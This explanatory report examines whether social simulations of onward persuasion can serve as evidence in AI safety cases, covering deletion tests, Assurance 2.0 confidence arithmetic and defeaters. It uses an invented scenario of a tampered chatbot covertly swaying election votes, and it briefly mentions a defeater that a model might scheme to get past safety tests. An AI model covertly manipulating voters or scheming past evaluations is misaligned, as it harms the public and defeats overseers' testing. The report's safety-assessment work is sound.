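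If people disagree about whether a piece of context is suitable, the developer can mark the link between the claim and the context and add a separate "confidence argument" for why the context is fit to use. A reviewer can also challenge the context directly with counter-evidence and, if the challenge succeeds, mark the context as defeated. A simulation used as context is therefore still open to scrutiny, provided the reviewer notices that there is something to dispute.

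A simulated value of R, the average number of other people whom each persuaded person persuades, could escape review if a safety case presents it as context. *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument* (Graydon, 2014) showed that the official definitions of context allow conflicting readings. Graydon gives the example of two reviewers who divide a large argument between them. One sees a list of hazards attached as context and thinks it merely explains a term. The other, checking a lower part of the argument, assumes that somebody has confirmed the list is complete. Neither checks it, and the system goes into service with a serious hazard that nobody has addressed.

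Graydon proposes using context only to explain terms and making anything that could be false a separate claim. In a reworked example about an insulin pump, the hazard list remains as context, but the developer must support a new claim that the list contains all credible hazards. The 2021 standard still allows broader uses of context. For a spread estimate, Graydon's approach would mean defining R in the context and stating its value in a claim.

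### The deletion test

A reviewer can tell whether the simulation is evidence or context by deleting it and every number taken from it, then rereading the argument. If any claim is now less well supported, the simulation was evidence, and the developer has to defend it as evidence, whatever they called it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group has a similar test for the notes that explain how an argument fits together. An author should be able to remove them all without affecting the argument's logic.

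Suppose a safety case contains the sentence "about 9,000 votes would change" and describes the simulation behind it in an appendix. Without the appendix, the sentence would still be there, but nothing would support it.

Other evidence may depend on the simulation too. A developer might argue that the simulation is unnecessary because five experts also think R is low. If those experts saw the simulation's results before answering, the reviewer has to delete their answers as well. The working group calls this problem dependency and gives the example of two kinds of evidence that start from the same flawed model.

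Deleting context can also damage an argument by making its claim unclear. If the definition of "campaign" is removed, for example, readers no longer know exactly what the claim means. Deleting evidence leaves the meaning clear but gives readers less reason to believe the claim.

Developers should decide how they will use a simulation before they run it. Otherwise they can cite a reassuring estimate as evidence and dismiss an alarming one as a mere illustration. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) similarly warns that safety cases written after the fact are prone to confirmation bias.

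### An illustrative argument

The following argument is an invented illustration, and so are its numbers. (A 2025 safety-case framework for manipulation concerns AI systems that manipulate a company's own staff, not populations.)

As before, a developer wants to release a chatbot that an intruder could secretly make favour one candidate in a national election. The top claim is "release does not pose unacceptable persuasion risk", and the context defines an unacceptable outcome as 50,000 or more changed votes. Four claims support it:

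1. Individual effect: talking to the tampered chatbot about the election changes the vote of at most one user in 200.
2. Exposure: at most 200,000 new people a day discuss the election with the chatbot.
3. Onward spread: R, counted in changed votes, is below 0.8.
4. Detection: staff discover the tampering and reverse it within ten days.

In ten days, at most 2 million people discuss the election with the tampered chatbot, and these conversations directly change at most 10,000 votes. With R below 0.8, onward persuasion multiplies this by less than five, so the total stays under 50,000.

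The developer can support the claim about individual effect with trials, the claim about exposure with usage records, and the claim about detection with drills in which a colleague secretly tampers with a test version. The developer has only a simulation to support the claim about onward spread.

The four claims may not establish the top claim, even if each has good support. An intruder could make the chatbot subtler, so that it changes only one vote in 400 but goes unnoticed for 30 days. It would then change 15,000 votes directly, and with R just below 0.8 the total would approach 75,000. If the trials used a forceful version and the drills an obvious one, both results could be correct but provide little evidence about this intruder. The developer would have to use the same range of versions in the trials and the drills.

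### The simulation in each of its four roles

A simulation could serve in this argument as direct evidence, as the source of a number used elsewhere, as a way to generate scenarios to test, or as background.

| Role | Claim it could support | Warrant needed | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct evidence | R is below 0.8. | Simulated people pass on political arguments, and give in to them, about as often as real people do. | Researchers have compared how real and simulated people react to messages, but not how they persuade each other. |
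| Source of a number | At most 200,000 new people a day discuss the election with the chatbot, even if users recommend it to friends. | The simulation includes everything that could cause a surge in use. | Many undecided voters look for advice in the last days before an election, and the simulation has no election date. |
| Generator of scenarios | The drills covered every tactic that could stay hidden for more than ten days. | An intruder would not find a tactic that the simulation missed. | All the simulated people speak one language, and an intruder could tamper only with answers in another. |
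| Background | None. A simulated curve shows readers what onward spread means. | None, as long as no claim depends on the curve. | Reviewers who see the curve level off may conclude that spread will stay small. |

The defeater for direct evidence currently applies to most simulations of persuasion. A reviewer who raises it should make clear that the problem is the step from simulated people to real ones. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that it is easy to attack valid evidence when the real weakness is the conclusion drawn from it. A developer who thinks the reviewer doubts the simulation's results may respond with more runs, which would not show that the results apply to real people.

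A spread estimate can also supply a number for another calculation. Suppose usage records show 120,000 new people a day in ordinary weeks, and the developer uses a simulation to estimate that recommendations could raise this to 200,000. If the real peak is 400,000, the tampered chatbot could reach 4 million people in ten days and change 20,000 votes directly and close to 100,000 in total. The developer should therefore state the simulated peak as a separate claim instead of leaving it inside the calculation.

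Using the simulation to generate scenarios is helpful mainly if the developer doesn't claim to have covered every hazard. The working group advises authors to ask whether such a strong claim is justifiable, but also notes that a claim like "some hazards have been identified" is true and uninteresting. A reasonable middle course is to claim that the drills covered the ten tactics that stayed hidden longest in the simulation, plus all those known from past influence operations. That would be true even if the simulation were a poor model of society, although a reviewer might then ask why those ten tactics were worth drilling.

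A developer who says that a simulated curve is only background can check this by replacing it with a hand-drawn one. If the hand-drawn curve explains onward spread equally well, the developer should probably keep it, because nobody will mistake it for a result. A developer who objects that the simulated curve is more convincing was using it as evidence.

### Absolute, comparative and conditional claims

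"A tampered chatbot would change fewer than 50,000 votes" is an absolute claim. A reviewer can compare it directly with the limit, but supporting it requires the simulation to get the size of the effect roughly right. According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, a large margin would reassure many reviewers, but a deliberately pessimistic assessment that only just passes may be more persuasive than an optimistic one that passes easily. It is hard to make a simulated population reliably pessimistic, because some of its known biases exaggerate spread and others understate it. The developer could instead assume that R is 0.95, but the total would then be 200,000 votes, and the simulation would have contributed nothing.

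A developer could make the comparative claim that the new model causes no more spread than the previous one. Errors may cancel out in this comparison. If R is the same for both models and the new model persuades 5% more people directly, its total is 5% higher whatever the value of R.

But in that case the developer does not need a simulation, since trials with volunteers already show how many people each model persuades directly. A simulation adds something only if R differs between the models, perhaps because the new one writes catchier slogans. The errors then no longer cancel. Slogans that raise R from 0.45 to 0.50 increase the total by 10%, but an increase from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles it. The simulated people would also have to find the same slogans catchy as real people do. There is little reason to expect this, because in experiments on networks and communication, the simulations Zheng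 and colleagues tested got the direction of a difference wrong about as often as right.

A comparison between models can also depend on the measure. In tests described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Qwen3-Max persuaded more often than Doubao-Seed-1.8 (95.5% against 82.2%) but shifted opinions less on average (3.25 against 3.64). A developer could therefore truthfully call either model less persuasive, depending on which measure it reported.

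The developer could make a conditional claim that the total will stay below 50,000 votes as long as R stays under 0.8, which monitoring will check. This follows arithmetically from the other three claims in the illustration, so it holds even without the simulation. The developer still needs some reason to think that R will start under 0.8, since it would be reckless to release the chatbot just to find out. The simulation can supply part of that reason, and monitoring gives the developer a second chance to catch a mistake.

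This depends on whether monitoring can measure R. Surveys of users' friends are even less promising here than in a trial of a highly persuasive chatbot, because with R at 0.8 and 20 friends per user, only about one friend in 5,000 would change their vote as a result. The developer could instead track how often users repeat the chatbot's arguments to friends, but would then have to justify inferring changed votes from repeated arguments.

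Monitoring also has to lead to action in time. If R is really 0.90 and each round of persuasion takes a week, 10,000 votes changed directly by the chatbot grow to more than 50,000 within six weeks. Repairing the chatbot would not stop this spread, so the developer would need a way to lower R, such as telling affected users what had happened.

A condition can also be so narrow that the claim becomes useless. The working group gives the example of an argument that a system is safe on Tuesdays. A claim that a chatbot is harmless as long as voters never talk to each other would be equally useless.

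Despite these problems, a conditional claim is at present the most defensible use of a spread estimate. When evidence does not fully support a claim, the working group advises authors to weaken it and then revisit every claim above it. The top claim in the illustration would become "release does not pose unacceptable persuasion risk while R stays under 0.8". This is less reassuring than the original, but it lets a board or regulator see what the developer does not know.

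### Conditions for using simulations in policy

In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) call for further conditions before anyone uses a society simulated with language models in an important decision. They worry that somebody could misuse an accurate simulation and that an inaccurate one could mislead well-meaning officials. Both worries apply to persuasion. For example, a simulation that correctly showed how a campaign would spread would also help a propagandist plan one.

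Luo and colleagues argue that researchers cannot validate such simulations by comparing predictions with outcomes, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a different decision. A spread estimate has this problem, but it is less serious than they suggest, because a randomised trial can measure the average difference between groups even though nobody can observe both outcomes for a single person. Researchers could randomly assign whole towns to receive or not receive a harmless campaign, such as one encouraging blood donation, and check whether a simulation had predicted the difference. Political beliefs might spread differently, but the trial would still test the simulation against real outcomes.

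Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions. The first is not to treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. Language models tend to stereotype these groups, and the historical data that might be used to check the simulations often reflect discrimination. Before such a simulation plays a significant role in a decision, Luo and colleagues want researchers to collect data together with the group, compare the results with what its members report about their own experience, and disclose what the model cannot capture. If this is impossible, researchers should leave the group out of the simulation and disclose the omission prominently. A developer who followed this advice and left out recent immigrants, for example, could no longer claim that the simulation covers the whole electorate.

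The second precondition is that people should take part in simulations of themselves. They should help choose the scenarios, outcomes and behavioural assumptions before anyone builds the model. Later they should receive the results in plain language and have a formal chance to contest the interpretation. This is harder to arrange for an electorate than for a neighbourhood, although a developer could recruit a panel of voters. Plain-language results could also enable misuse by revealing which tactics work best. Luo and colleagues would count any divergence between the simulation and the community's own reports as a failure of the model. That seems too strict for persuasion, since people may not know what changed their minds.

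The third precondition, accountability, suits safety cases best. The official record should show who commissioned and validated the simulation and who chose its scenarios, and affected people should have a way to contest its use. Whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, especially if they have an interest in the result. An AI company that wants to release a model has an interest in a low spread estimate.

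Luo and colleagues also want simulation developers to publish reports on how they built and validated their simulations, who should interpret the results, and how earlier uses turned out. The part of such a report that explains why the validation was sufficient would amount to a written warrant.

They also warn that an imperfect result can gain authority once it enters an official record, and that people may calibrate later models against it. A developer could include a spread estimate as context in one safety case and cite it as an established baseline in the next, without anyone validating it in between.

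### A simulation that helped without proving anything

Practitioners have found simulations useful even when they fall well short of proof. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) worked for 16 months with five members of a university's emergency preparedness team. Their first prototype, the closest of those they built to a spread estimate, simulated 100 students reacting online to a lockdown announcement so that the team could see how misinterpretations might spread. The team members thought the problem was important but were sceptical of the simulation because they could not check it against reality. One pointed out that some of the real conversation would take place in private Discord channels or in other countries.

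The researchers and officials then simulated an evacuation of the stadium during the graduation ceremony, which is held every year and is easy to observe. A version with 3,000 agents was already useful for training volunteers. At the real ceremony in May 2025, the researchers noticed that family and friends made up more than half of the crowd, and that the worst congestion formed where students went to find them. They rebuilt the simulation with nearly 13,000 agents, including families. The officials judged that it matched their experience of a normal exit and began using it to explore emergencies.

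In a simulated storm, evacuating 80% of the crowd took 23% less time with an extra exit open, while moving the volunteer coordinators made little difference. The officials adopted new guidance for coordinators and separate procedures for different emergencies. The proposal for an extra exit went to a feasibility review.

The simulation was evidence for the extra exit by the deletion test, because the officials would have had less reason to expect a benefit without the simulation. But its match with the ceremony may make that evidence look stronger than it was. The researchers had watched the ceremony before they rebuilt the simulation, so some agreement was unsurprising, and a crowd that leaves calmly may behave differently during a bomb threat. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed a real emergency and did not test whether the new procedures make anyone safer.

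Li and colleagues recommend starting with situations that people can verify and extending the simulation gradually. They think this works best where a situation recurs, officials have the power to change something, and the outcomes are concrete. They say the governance of online misinformation often lacks a stable baseline. An AI developer could first test a simulation on the nearest equivalent to a graduation ceremony, such as how news of a new chatbot feature spreads among users. Applying the simulation to political persuasion would still require a warrant, because people may share product news much more freely than their political opinions.

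### The alternative is often unstated judgement

Even if reviewers rejected all simulations, developers would still have to take some view of onward spread. A safety case that counts only the people who talk to the chatbot in effect assumes that R is zero. In other cases, an expert may decide that onward spread is too small to matter, without anyone writing down why. The university's emergency team had relied largely on experience and discussion. One official told Li and colleagues that the team's discussion exercises involved "a kind of blank human", with everyone implicitly behaving the same way.

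Expert judgement about AI persuasion is not very consistent either. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) surveyed selected researchers about which persuasion scenarios are riskiest, and their answers were highly mixed.

This is the best argument for admitting simulations as evidence. To build an agent-based model, a developer has to write down how often people pass on a message and how easily others believe it. A reviewer can dispute one of these assumptions, change it and see how the result changes, which is impossible with an unstated hunch. The deletion test also applies to the hunch. If the claim would be weaker without the hunch, then the hunch is evidence, and the developer must give the reviewer a warrant for it, such as a record of the expert's past forecasts.

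A sceptic could reply that a simulation often just makes the same hunch look more impressive. Olejnik and colleagues, for example, chose the update rate that partly determined how far their simulated civilians changed their beliefs. In a language-model population, many assumptions are also hidden inside the model, where a reviewer cannot simply change them. An expert who admits that R could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 may be more helpful than a simulation that gives 0.45.

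The sceptic is right that many simulations deserve little weight. But excluding them would not improve the hunches, so it makes more sense to hold simulations and hunches to the same standard. In the illustration, the developer could present the simulated value and the expert's range together, with a warrant for each, and plan for the higher figure. If R could be as high as 0.9, the chatbot would have to change fewer than 5,000 votes directly to keep the total under 50,000. The developer could do this by detecting tampering in less than five days instead of ten, and could run drills to test whether its staff are fast enough.

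## How much confidence can a simulation add?

The same simulation can lower confidence in a whole safety case or remove most of the remaining doubt about a single claim, depending on its place in the argument and how much it overlaps with the other evidence. Safety engineers can estimate this effect numerically, but many of them distrust the results.

Confidence here means the probability somebody should assign to a claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20, listeners can be 95% confident in the next one. Nobody has a comparable record for spread estimates, so confidence in them has to come from examining the argument and its evidence.

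### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building safety cases and judging how much to trust them. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced it in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), partly because they had seen that existing safety cases worked poorly for machine learning. Barrett and colleagues applied it to part of a safety case for cyber misuse. They started from a published template that lacked warrants, an omission Feakins and colleagues later criticised, and wrote the warrants out.

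The developer first makes a positive case, arguing from the evidence to the top claim in steps as close to strict logic as possible. In Barrett and colleagues' example, the top claim is that a company could detect a new type of cyber attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. Monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within the next five, and the company shuts the system down within one more. The warrant is that these steps follow each other without delay.

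The developer and outside critics then search for defeaters. In the example, one defeater is that real attacks have gone unnoticed for many weeks, and another is that managers under pressure to keep the system online might ignore the shutdown procedure. Both would also apply to a chatbot that an intruder had tampered with before an election. Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of criticism: by the team itself, by coworkers not involved in the case, and by outsiders. People who write a safety case for their own product want it to succeed, so the critics' job is to try to show that it fails.

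Finally, somebody assesses any remaining doubts and decides whether the risk they leave is acceptable. Barrett and colleagues suggest separately considering doubts about the outside world, which a developer cannot control. For persuasion, one such doubt is whether a political scandal might make voters discuss the election far more than usual.

Under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater (a specific doubt about a claim) leaves that claim unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, including the safety case's top-level claim. Most persuasion simulations face an unresolved doubt about whether simulated people influence each other as real people do. A developer who follows Assurance 2.0 has to resolve this doubt, weaken the claim, or show that the remaining risk is negligible. It cannot lower its confidence in the simulation from 90% to 60% instead. Showing that the risk is negligible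 would be difficult, because when R, the average number of others whom each persuaded person persuades, is close to 1, a small error in R can cause a much larger error in the estimated total number of people persuaded.

### Three kinds of defeater

Suppose a simulation gives a value of 0.45 for R, and the developer cites it to support the claim that R is below 0.8. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds of defeater, and each could apply here:

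- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. For example, researchers follow the friends of real chatbot users and estimate that R is about 0.9.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. For example, a programming error makes the simulated people forget every conversation overnight, so they rarely pass anything on.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim. For example, the program works as intended, but the language model that plays the voters gives up false beliefs more readily than people do.

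Only the rebutting defeater is a reason to think that R is high. The other two would leave a reviewer believing roughly what they believed before seeing the simulation, which may still be that R is probably low.

### What the evidence adds

A developer can therefore end up very confident in a claim without having learned much from the simulation. To detect this, Assurance 2.0 compares belief in the claim before and after the evidence. P(C) is the probability of the claim before the evidence, and P(C|E) is its probability after. Barrett and colleagues give two measures of the difference, named after the economist John Maynard Keynes and the philosopher Ellery Eells:

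Keynes: log [P(C|E) / P(C)]

Eells: P(C|E) − P(C)

Here are three invented reviewers who see a simulation with a low value of R. The table uses natural logarithms.

| Confidence before | Confidence after | Keynes | Eells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 20% | 1.39 | 0.15 |

The first reviewer ends up the most confident, but almost none of that confidence comes from the simulation. The simulation raised confidence most for the reviewer who started at 50% by Eells's measure, but for the one who started at 5% by Keynes's. Barrett and colleagues see some value in using several measures, and note that Assurance 2.0 does not specify how much weight is enough.

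A safety case should therefore record what reviewers believed about R before they saw the simulation. Many people would guess that political arguments seldom spread far, so a low value may only confirm what they already thought. A low value is even weaker evidence if the simulation would probably have produced one whatever the true value of R.

### When every part has to hold

Barrett and colleagues' seven-day argument has seven components: three links from evidence to a claim, a warrant for each link, and the warrant that joins the three claims. If every component has to hold and they are independent, the confidence in the whole is the product of the seven. To be 95% confident overall, with equal confidence p in each component, the developer needs

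p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993.

Each component therefore needs 99.3% confidence. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach this level when experts must judge uncertain future events, and a complete safety case has many more than seven components. With made-up confidence values between 60% and 90%, their seven components gave an overall confidence of only 17%.

The following extension is an illustration. Suppose one of the seven components is a simulation that deserves 80% confidence, and the other six are still at 99.3%:

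0.993⁶ × 0.80 ≈ 0.77

With 80% confidence in the simulation, confidence in the whole safety case falls from 95% to about 77%. Perfecting the other six components would raise it only to 80%, while raising confidence in the simulation to 90% would bring the total to 86%. The developer should therefore spend its next month validating the simulation. The 77% figure assumes that the components are independent, but this hardly matters, because the total lies between about 76% and 80% however they depend on each other.

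Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend multiplying confidence this way for general use. The product falls with almost every claim a developer adds, so a thorough safety case can look worse than a careless one. They still consider multiplication correct for the three claims in the seven-day example, because each claim builds on the one before.

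For a tampered chatbot, multiplication would be somewhat too pessimistic. If R turned out to be 0.85 instead of 0.8, but the chatbot reached only half as many people as the developer had allowed for, the number of changed votes could still be within the limit. A developer can account for this by putting the probability inside the claim. It could claim that the chance of a campaign changing 50,000 or more votes is below 5%, rather than that a campaign would change fewer than 50,000, and calculate that chance from a range of values for R, reach and the other quantities. Bloomfield and Rushby have long preferred this approach where the goal is a probability for the system itself. But the developer would still have to justify the range for R, which is the hardest part.

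### Two supports for one claim

The same simulation looks much better beside other evidence for the same claim. Suppose a field study of users and their friends gives 95% confidence that R is below 0.8, and the simulation gives 80%. These numbers are again invented. The doubts are 5% and 20%, and if the two supports are independent, the doubts multiply:

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

Confidence in the claim rises to 99%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this rule the product of doubts. They reason that each support rules out some of the ways the claim could be false, so doubt remains only about those that neither rules out. In their example, software tests give 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, an automated analysis of the code gives 90%, and the two together give 99.5%.

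How much the simulation adds depends on how independent it is of the field study. If it rules out only possibilities that the field study has already ruled out, it adds nothing and confidence stays at 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat independence as a separate claim and multiply by their confidence in it. If they are only 90% sure that the tests and the analysis are independent enough, their 99.5% falls to 89.5%, which is less than the tests gave alone. The result makes sense as a deliberately cautious figure but not as an estimate of what to believe, because adding an analysis does not make the tests less convincing. A developer in this position could rely on the stronger support alone.

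Multiplying doubts can also count the same prior belief twice. Suppose a reviewer was 80% confident that R was low before seeing any evidence, and was still 80% confident after seeing the simulation. The reviewer learned nothing from the simulation, yet multiplying the remaining 20% doubt by the field study's 5% would cut the doubt to 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby tell assessors to check the weight of each piece of evidence before they calculate confidence, which would catch this error.

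### Why agreement may add little

Barrett and colleagues give a formula for how much a second piece of evidence, E₂, adds to a first, E₁:

P(C | E₂ and E₁) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The left side is the factor by which confidence in the claim grows. Given the first result, the right side compares how likely the second result was if the claim is true with how likely it was overall. A second result that was already expected after the first adds little confidence.

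Suppose a simulation has left a reviewer 80% confident that R is below 0.8. As a second piece of evidence, the developer could commission a field study that has a 95% chance of finding a low R if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The overall chance of a low result is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80. If the study finds a low R, the reviewer's confidence rises by a factor of 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, to 95%.

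The developer could instead build a second simulation with the same language model. Because it would repeat most of the first one's errors, it might have a 98% chance of giving a low R if the claim is true and a 90% chance if it is false. A low result is therefore likely either way, with an overall chance of about 96%, so it would raise the reviewer's confidence by a factor of only 1.02, from 80% to 81%.

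Repeating a simulation with another company's language model may not add much confidence, since models tested on persuasive arguments from Reddit agreed with each other much more than with people. An agent-based model with explicit rules would avoid that problem. But if its author set the rules using the same volunteer trial that the first simulation relies on, unrepresentative volunteers would distort both. Two models can also share an assumption, such as that people discuss politics as often in the last week of a campaign as at any other time.

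A field study and a simulation can lose their independence too. If the developer adjusts the simulation until it reproduces the field study's value of R, the two are guaranteed to agree, so the simulation no longer adds support for that value. It may still help predict what would happen under other conditions, but the developer would have to test those predictions against new data.

### Where do the probabilities come from?

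Someone has to supply the initial probabilities for all these calculations. Barrett and colleagues tried the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. They had no human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, and assigned them 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst.

In an initial test, the panel gave probabilities for 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. Its probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters, meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened. The panel then estimated how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was to hold. It put seven between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that a model might scheme to get past the tests, at 19%. Across ten repetitions, each estimate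 typically varied by only four to seven percentage points.

Barrett and colleagues count this consistency as an advantage, although they expect developers to use human experts for now, possibly with help from AI. But one model playing 50 roles does not provide 50 independent opinions, for the same reason that a simulated electorate is not a sample of voters. If such a panel judged a population simulated by a language model, it might overlook the same things the simulation does, and its approval would then add little confidence, even if repeated many times.

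### The dispute over numerical confidence

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA review of 12 methods, gives examples where nine of them produce implausible results. One example concerned a system with 21 hazards. When the evidence about one hazard changed from good to very bad, the system's overall safety score fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. When Graydon and Holloway then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system, the score dropped to 0.08. A developer could exploit such a method by combining a weak estimate of how persuasion spreads with many well-tested claims about single conversations.

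Graydon and Holloway also found no trustworthy source for the probabilities that the methods need. They concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. They suggested checking whether different analysts reach similar results and whether systems with low scores have more accidents. They added that consistent results are not enough, since a method that always gave medium confidence would be consistent.

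Practitioners seem to share these doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Diemert, Shortt and Weber, who interviewed 19 people about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, five had no clear opinion, and one had a positive view. That person had used Bayesian networks, which model how claims depend on each other, and had found that experts could provide useful probabilities for them.

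Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the example with 21 hazards does not undermine Assurance 2.0, because the very bad evidence would fail the logical check before anybody calculated a score. This answers the extreme case but is less helpful for a simulation that passes the check and deserves only moderate confidence. The score then depends heavily on the choice of formula. In their own worked example, three claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80% can give an overall confidence anywhere from 55% to 99.7%, depending on how the claims relate to each other. A reviewer has to determine that relationship before choosing a formula.

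Bloomfield and Rushby mainly defend the numbers as a way to compare arguments and decide where more work is worthwhile. In slides for NCC Group (2024), Bloomfield described the purpose as to "explore assessments and tradeoffs, not deliver verdict". Barrett and colleagues reached the same view after trying the method. They calculated that resolving the doubt about detecting attacks would raise confidence in their seven-day claim from 17% to 25%, while resolving the doubt about the shutdown would raise it only to 20%. The developer should probably start with detection, even if the 17% figure is unreliable.

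Verbal and numerical estimates can both mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American decision-makers understood "fair chance" in different ways. They also mention the Challenger space shuttle disaster, before which managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. For spread estimates, false precision seems the greater danger at present, because an executive who sees "80% confidence" may assume that somebody measured it. It is safer to report that validating the simulation would help more than another trial of single conversations. A board can act on that comparison even if the 80% is only a rough judgement.

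*Defeater Cards* (June 2026), a proposal for documenting doubts about a safety case, or "defeaters", warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. It recommends recording the reasons for raising or dismissing each defeater, and the assumptions behind them. For example, if a developer dismisses the worry that simulated voters give up false beliefs too easily, the record should name the comparison with real people that justified this. Reviewers will then know to reopen the question if the developer switches to another language model.

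## Are simulations better at ruling risks in than ruling them out?

A social simulation is usually better at showing that a persuasion risk deserves attention than at showing that the risk is acceptably low. But this depends on how often it misses real dangers and how often it raises false alarms, and nobody knows either rate for AI persuasion.

### One alarming run and a thousand quiet ones

A developer can rule a risk in by finding one believable route to serious harm, but ruling it out requires showing that no such route exists, which is a much bigger claim.

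Suppose a developer simulates a campaign 1,000 times, and in one run a false claim reaches half the population. That run shows that the simulation's assumptions allow mass persuasion, and the developer can trace how it happened. If instead the claim never spreads widely in any of the 1,000 runs, the developer can be 95% confident that it would do so in fewer than 0.3% of runs. But this figure describes only the simulation. If the simulation leaves out private group chats, another million runs would provide no evidence about a rumour that spreads through them.

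Any simulation leaves out a great deal. *Modeling the Possible* (Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues) summarises an argument that real social systems can behave in many more ways than network models of them, partly because the models usually keep the network's structure fixed. In a real campaign, people who come to share a belief may find each other and form new groups. Little may also happen in a population simulated with language models because its members are too alike, the "average persona" problem that Wu and colleagues describe.

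### Why nobody can verify a model of a society

*Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) explains why a model that matches the available data may still be wrong. Several of its examples come from Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a proposed site for burying nuclear waste, where scientists were using computer models to judge whether the waste would stay in place. A developer would use a spread estimate in a similar way.

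They use "verify" to mean demonstrating that a model is true. They argue that this is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where nothing from outside can affect the result. Groundwater is an open system. Scientists have incomplete data about the rock, and they apply small-scale measurements to blocks that may be kilometres wide. Persuasion researchers have the same problem when they measure single conversations and apply the results to an electorate.

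A match with observations does not solve this, because different models can produce the same output and two errors can cancel out. Suppose real people pass an argument on to ten friends and persuade 5% of them, while simulated people tell two friends and persuade 25%. Either way, each persuaded person persuades 0.5 others on average (the number called R earlier), so the simulation reproduces the real total. If the platform then stops people from forwarding a message to more than two friends, the real R falls to 0.1 but the simulated R stays at 0.5, and the developer wrongly concludes that the safeguard has no effect.

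Modellers often tune a model on half of their data and test it on the other half. Oreskes and colleagues object that the model almost always needs more tuning at the second stage, so the supposed test becomes part of the tuning. They also cite a review of five models that other scientists had checked against later events, and none of the models had predicted those events accurately. Such models typically fail because they misrepresent how the system works or because conditions change in ways the modellers did not anticipate.

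Oreskes and colleagues show that data can expose a faulty model but can never prove a model true. This does not by itself favour alarms over reassuring results, because an alarm from an unproven model is just as unproven. The asymmetry comes from the difference between claiming that a route to harm exists and claiming that none does. Oreskes and colleagues' practical advice still supports the asymmetry. They think models are most useful for challenging existing beliefs, and that scientists should be suspicious when asked to validate a predetermined result. A developer could follow this advice by using a simulation to try to disprove its own claim that onward spread is negligible.

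### How-possibly explanations

An alarming simulation run provides what philosophers call a how-possibly explanation, an account of how something could happen, which may not be how it does happen. Knuuttila and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher William Dray, who in 1957 applied it to historical events that seem surprising. A historian may know that the Roman Empire fell and still wonder how that was possible. Similarly, a simulation can explain how a chatbot that barely affects individuals could change an election.

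Critics can reply that "possibly" means very little here. Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, distinguishes real-world possibilities from merely logical ones. When first published, a highly simplified agent-based model typically shows only that an outcome follows from the model's rules. Nobody yet knows under what real conditions, if any, the outcome would occur, so Šešelja calls the result an "epistemically opaque" how-possibly explanation.

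Such results can be fragile. One well-known family of models suggested that scientists can do worse when they share more information. Later researchers found that this held for only a small part of the relevant range of settings, and that it disappeared when they changed some of the simplifying assumptions. A finding of persuasion risk could disappear just as easily. A simulation with R set above 1 will produce a large spread, but that result only reflects the modeller's choice of R.

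Ignorance about persuasion makes this worse. If a scenario counts as possible whenever it is compatible with what people know, then the less they know, the more scenarios are possible. Knuuttila and colleagues quote the philosopher John Norton's complaint that this standard lets people assert possibilities "where prudence would dictate silence".

An alarm alone rules in a scenario to investigate, but it does not yet show that the risk is real enough to justify expensive safeguards. Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, argues for distinguishing several types of possibility when probabilities are not available. Curry (2019), in *What's the worst case?*, a blog post on climate scenarios that builds on Betz's work, turns this into a scale. An outcome that has already happened under comparable conditions ranks high. An outcome that depends on a simulation and on the plausibility of its inputs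 ranks much lower, and most simulated alarms about AI persuasion belong there. To move a scenario up the scale, a developer can check each of its steps against evidence, such as whether people repeat a chatbot's arguments to their friends and whether the friends believe them.

How much of this checking is necessary depends on who has the burden of proof. Curry notes that confirming a scenario requires showing that it is possible, while dismissing it requires showing that it is impossible. In a safety case, the developer has to dismiss the scenario, so even a moderately credible warning is a problem for the developer. Google DeepMind's "cannot rule out" designation works on the same principle.

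Dethier (2023), in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models*, objects to the idea that models of complex systems show only possibilities. Climate models are full of simplifications, yet models from as far back as the 1970s predicted the relationship between greenhouse gases and temperature quite well. Someone who starts with no idea how strong that relationship is should narrow their range of estimates after seeing the models' results. Dethier argues that a purely possibilist reading would make scientists throw away useful information, because they couldn't use the models to learn about the outer limits of what could happen.

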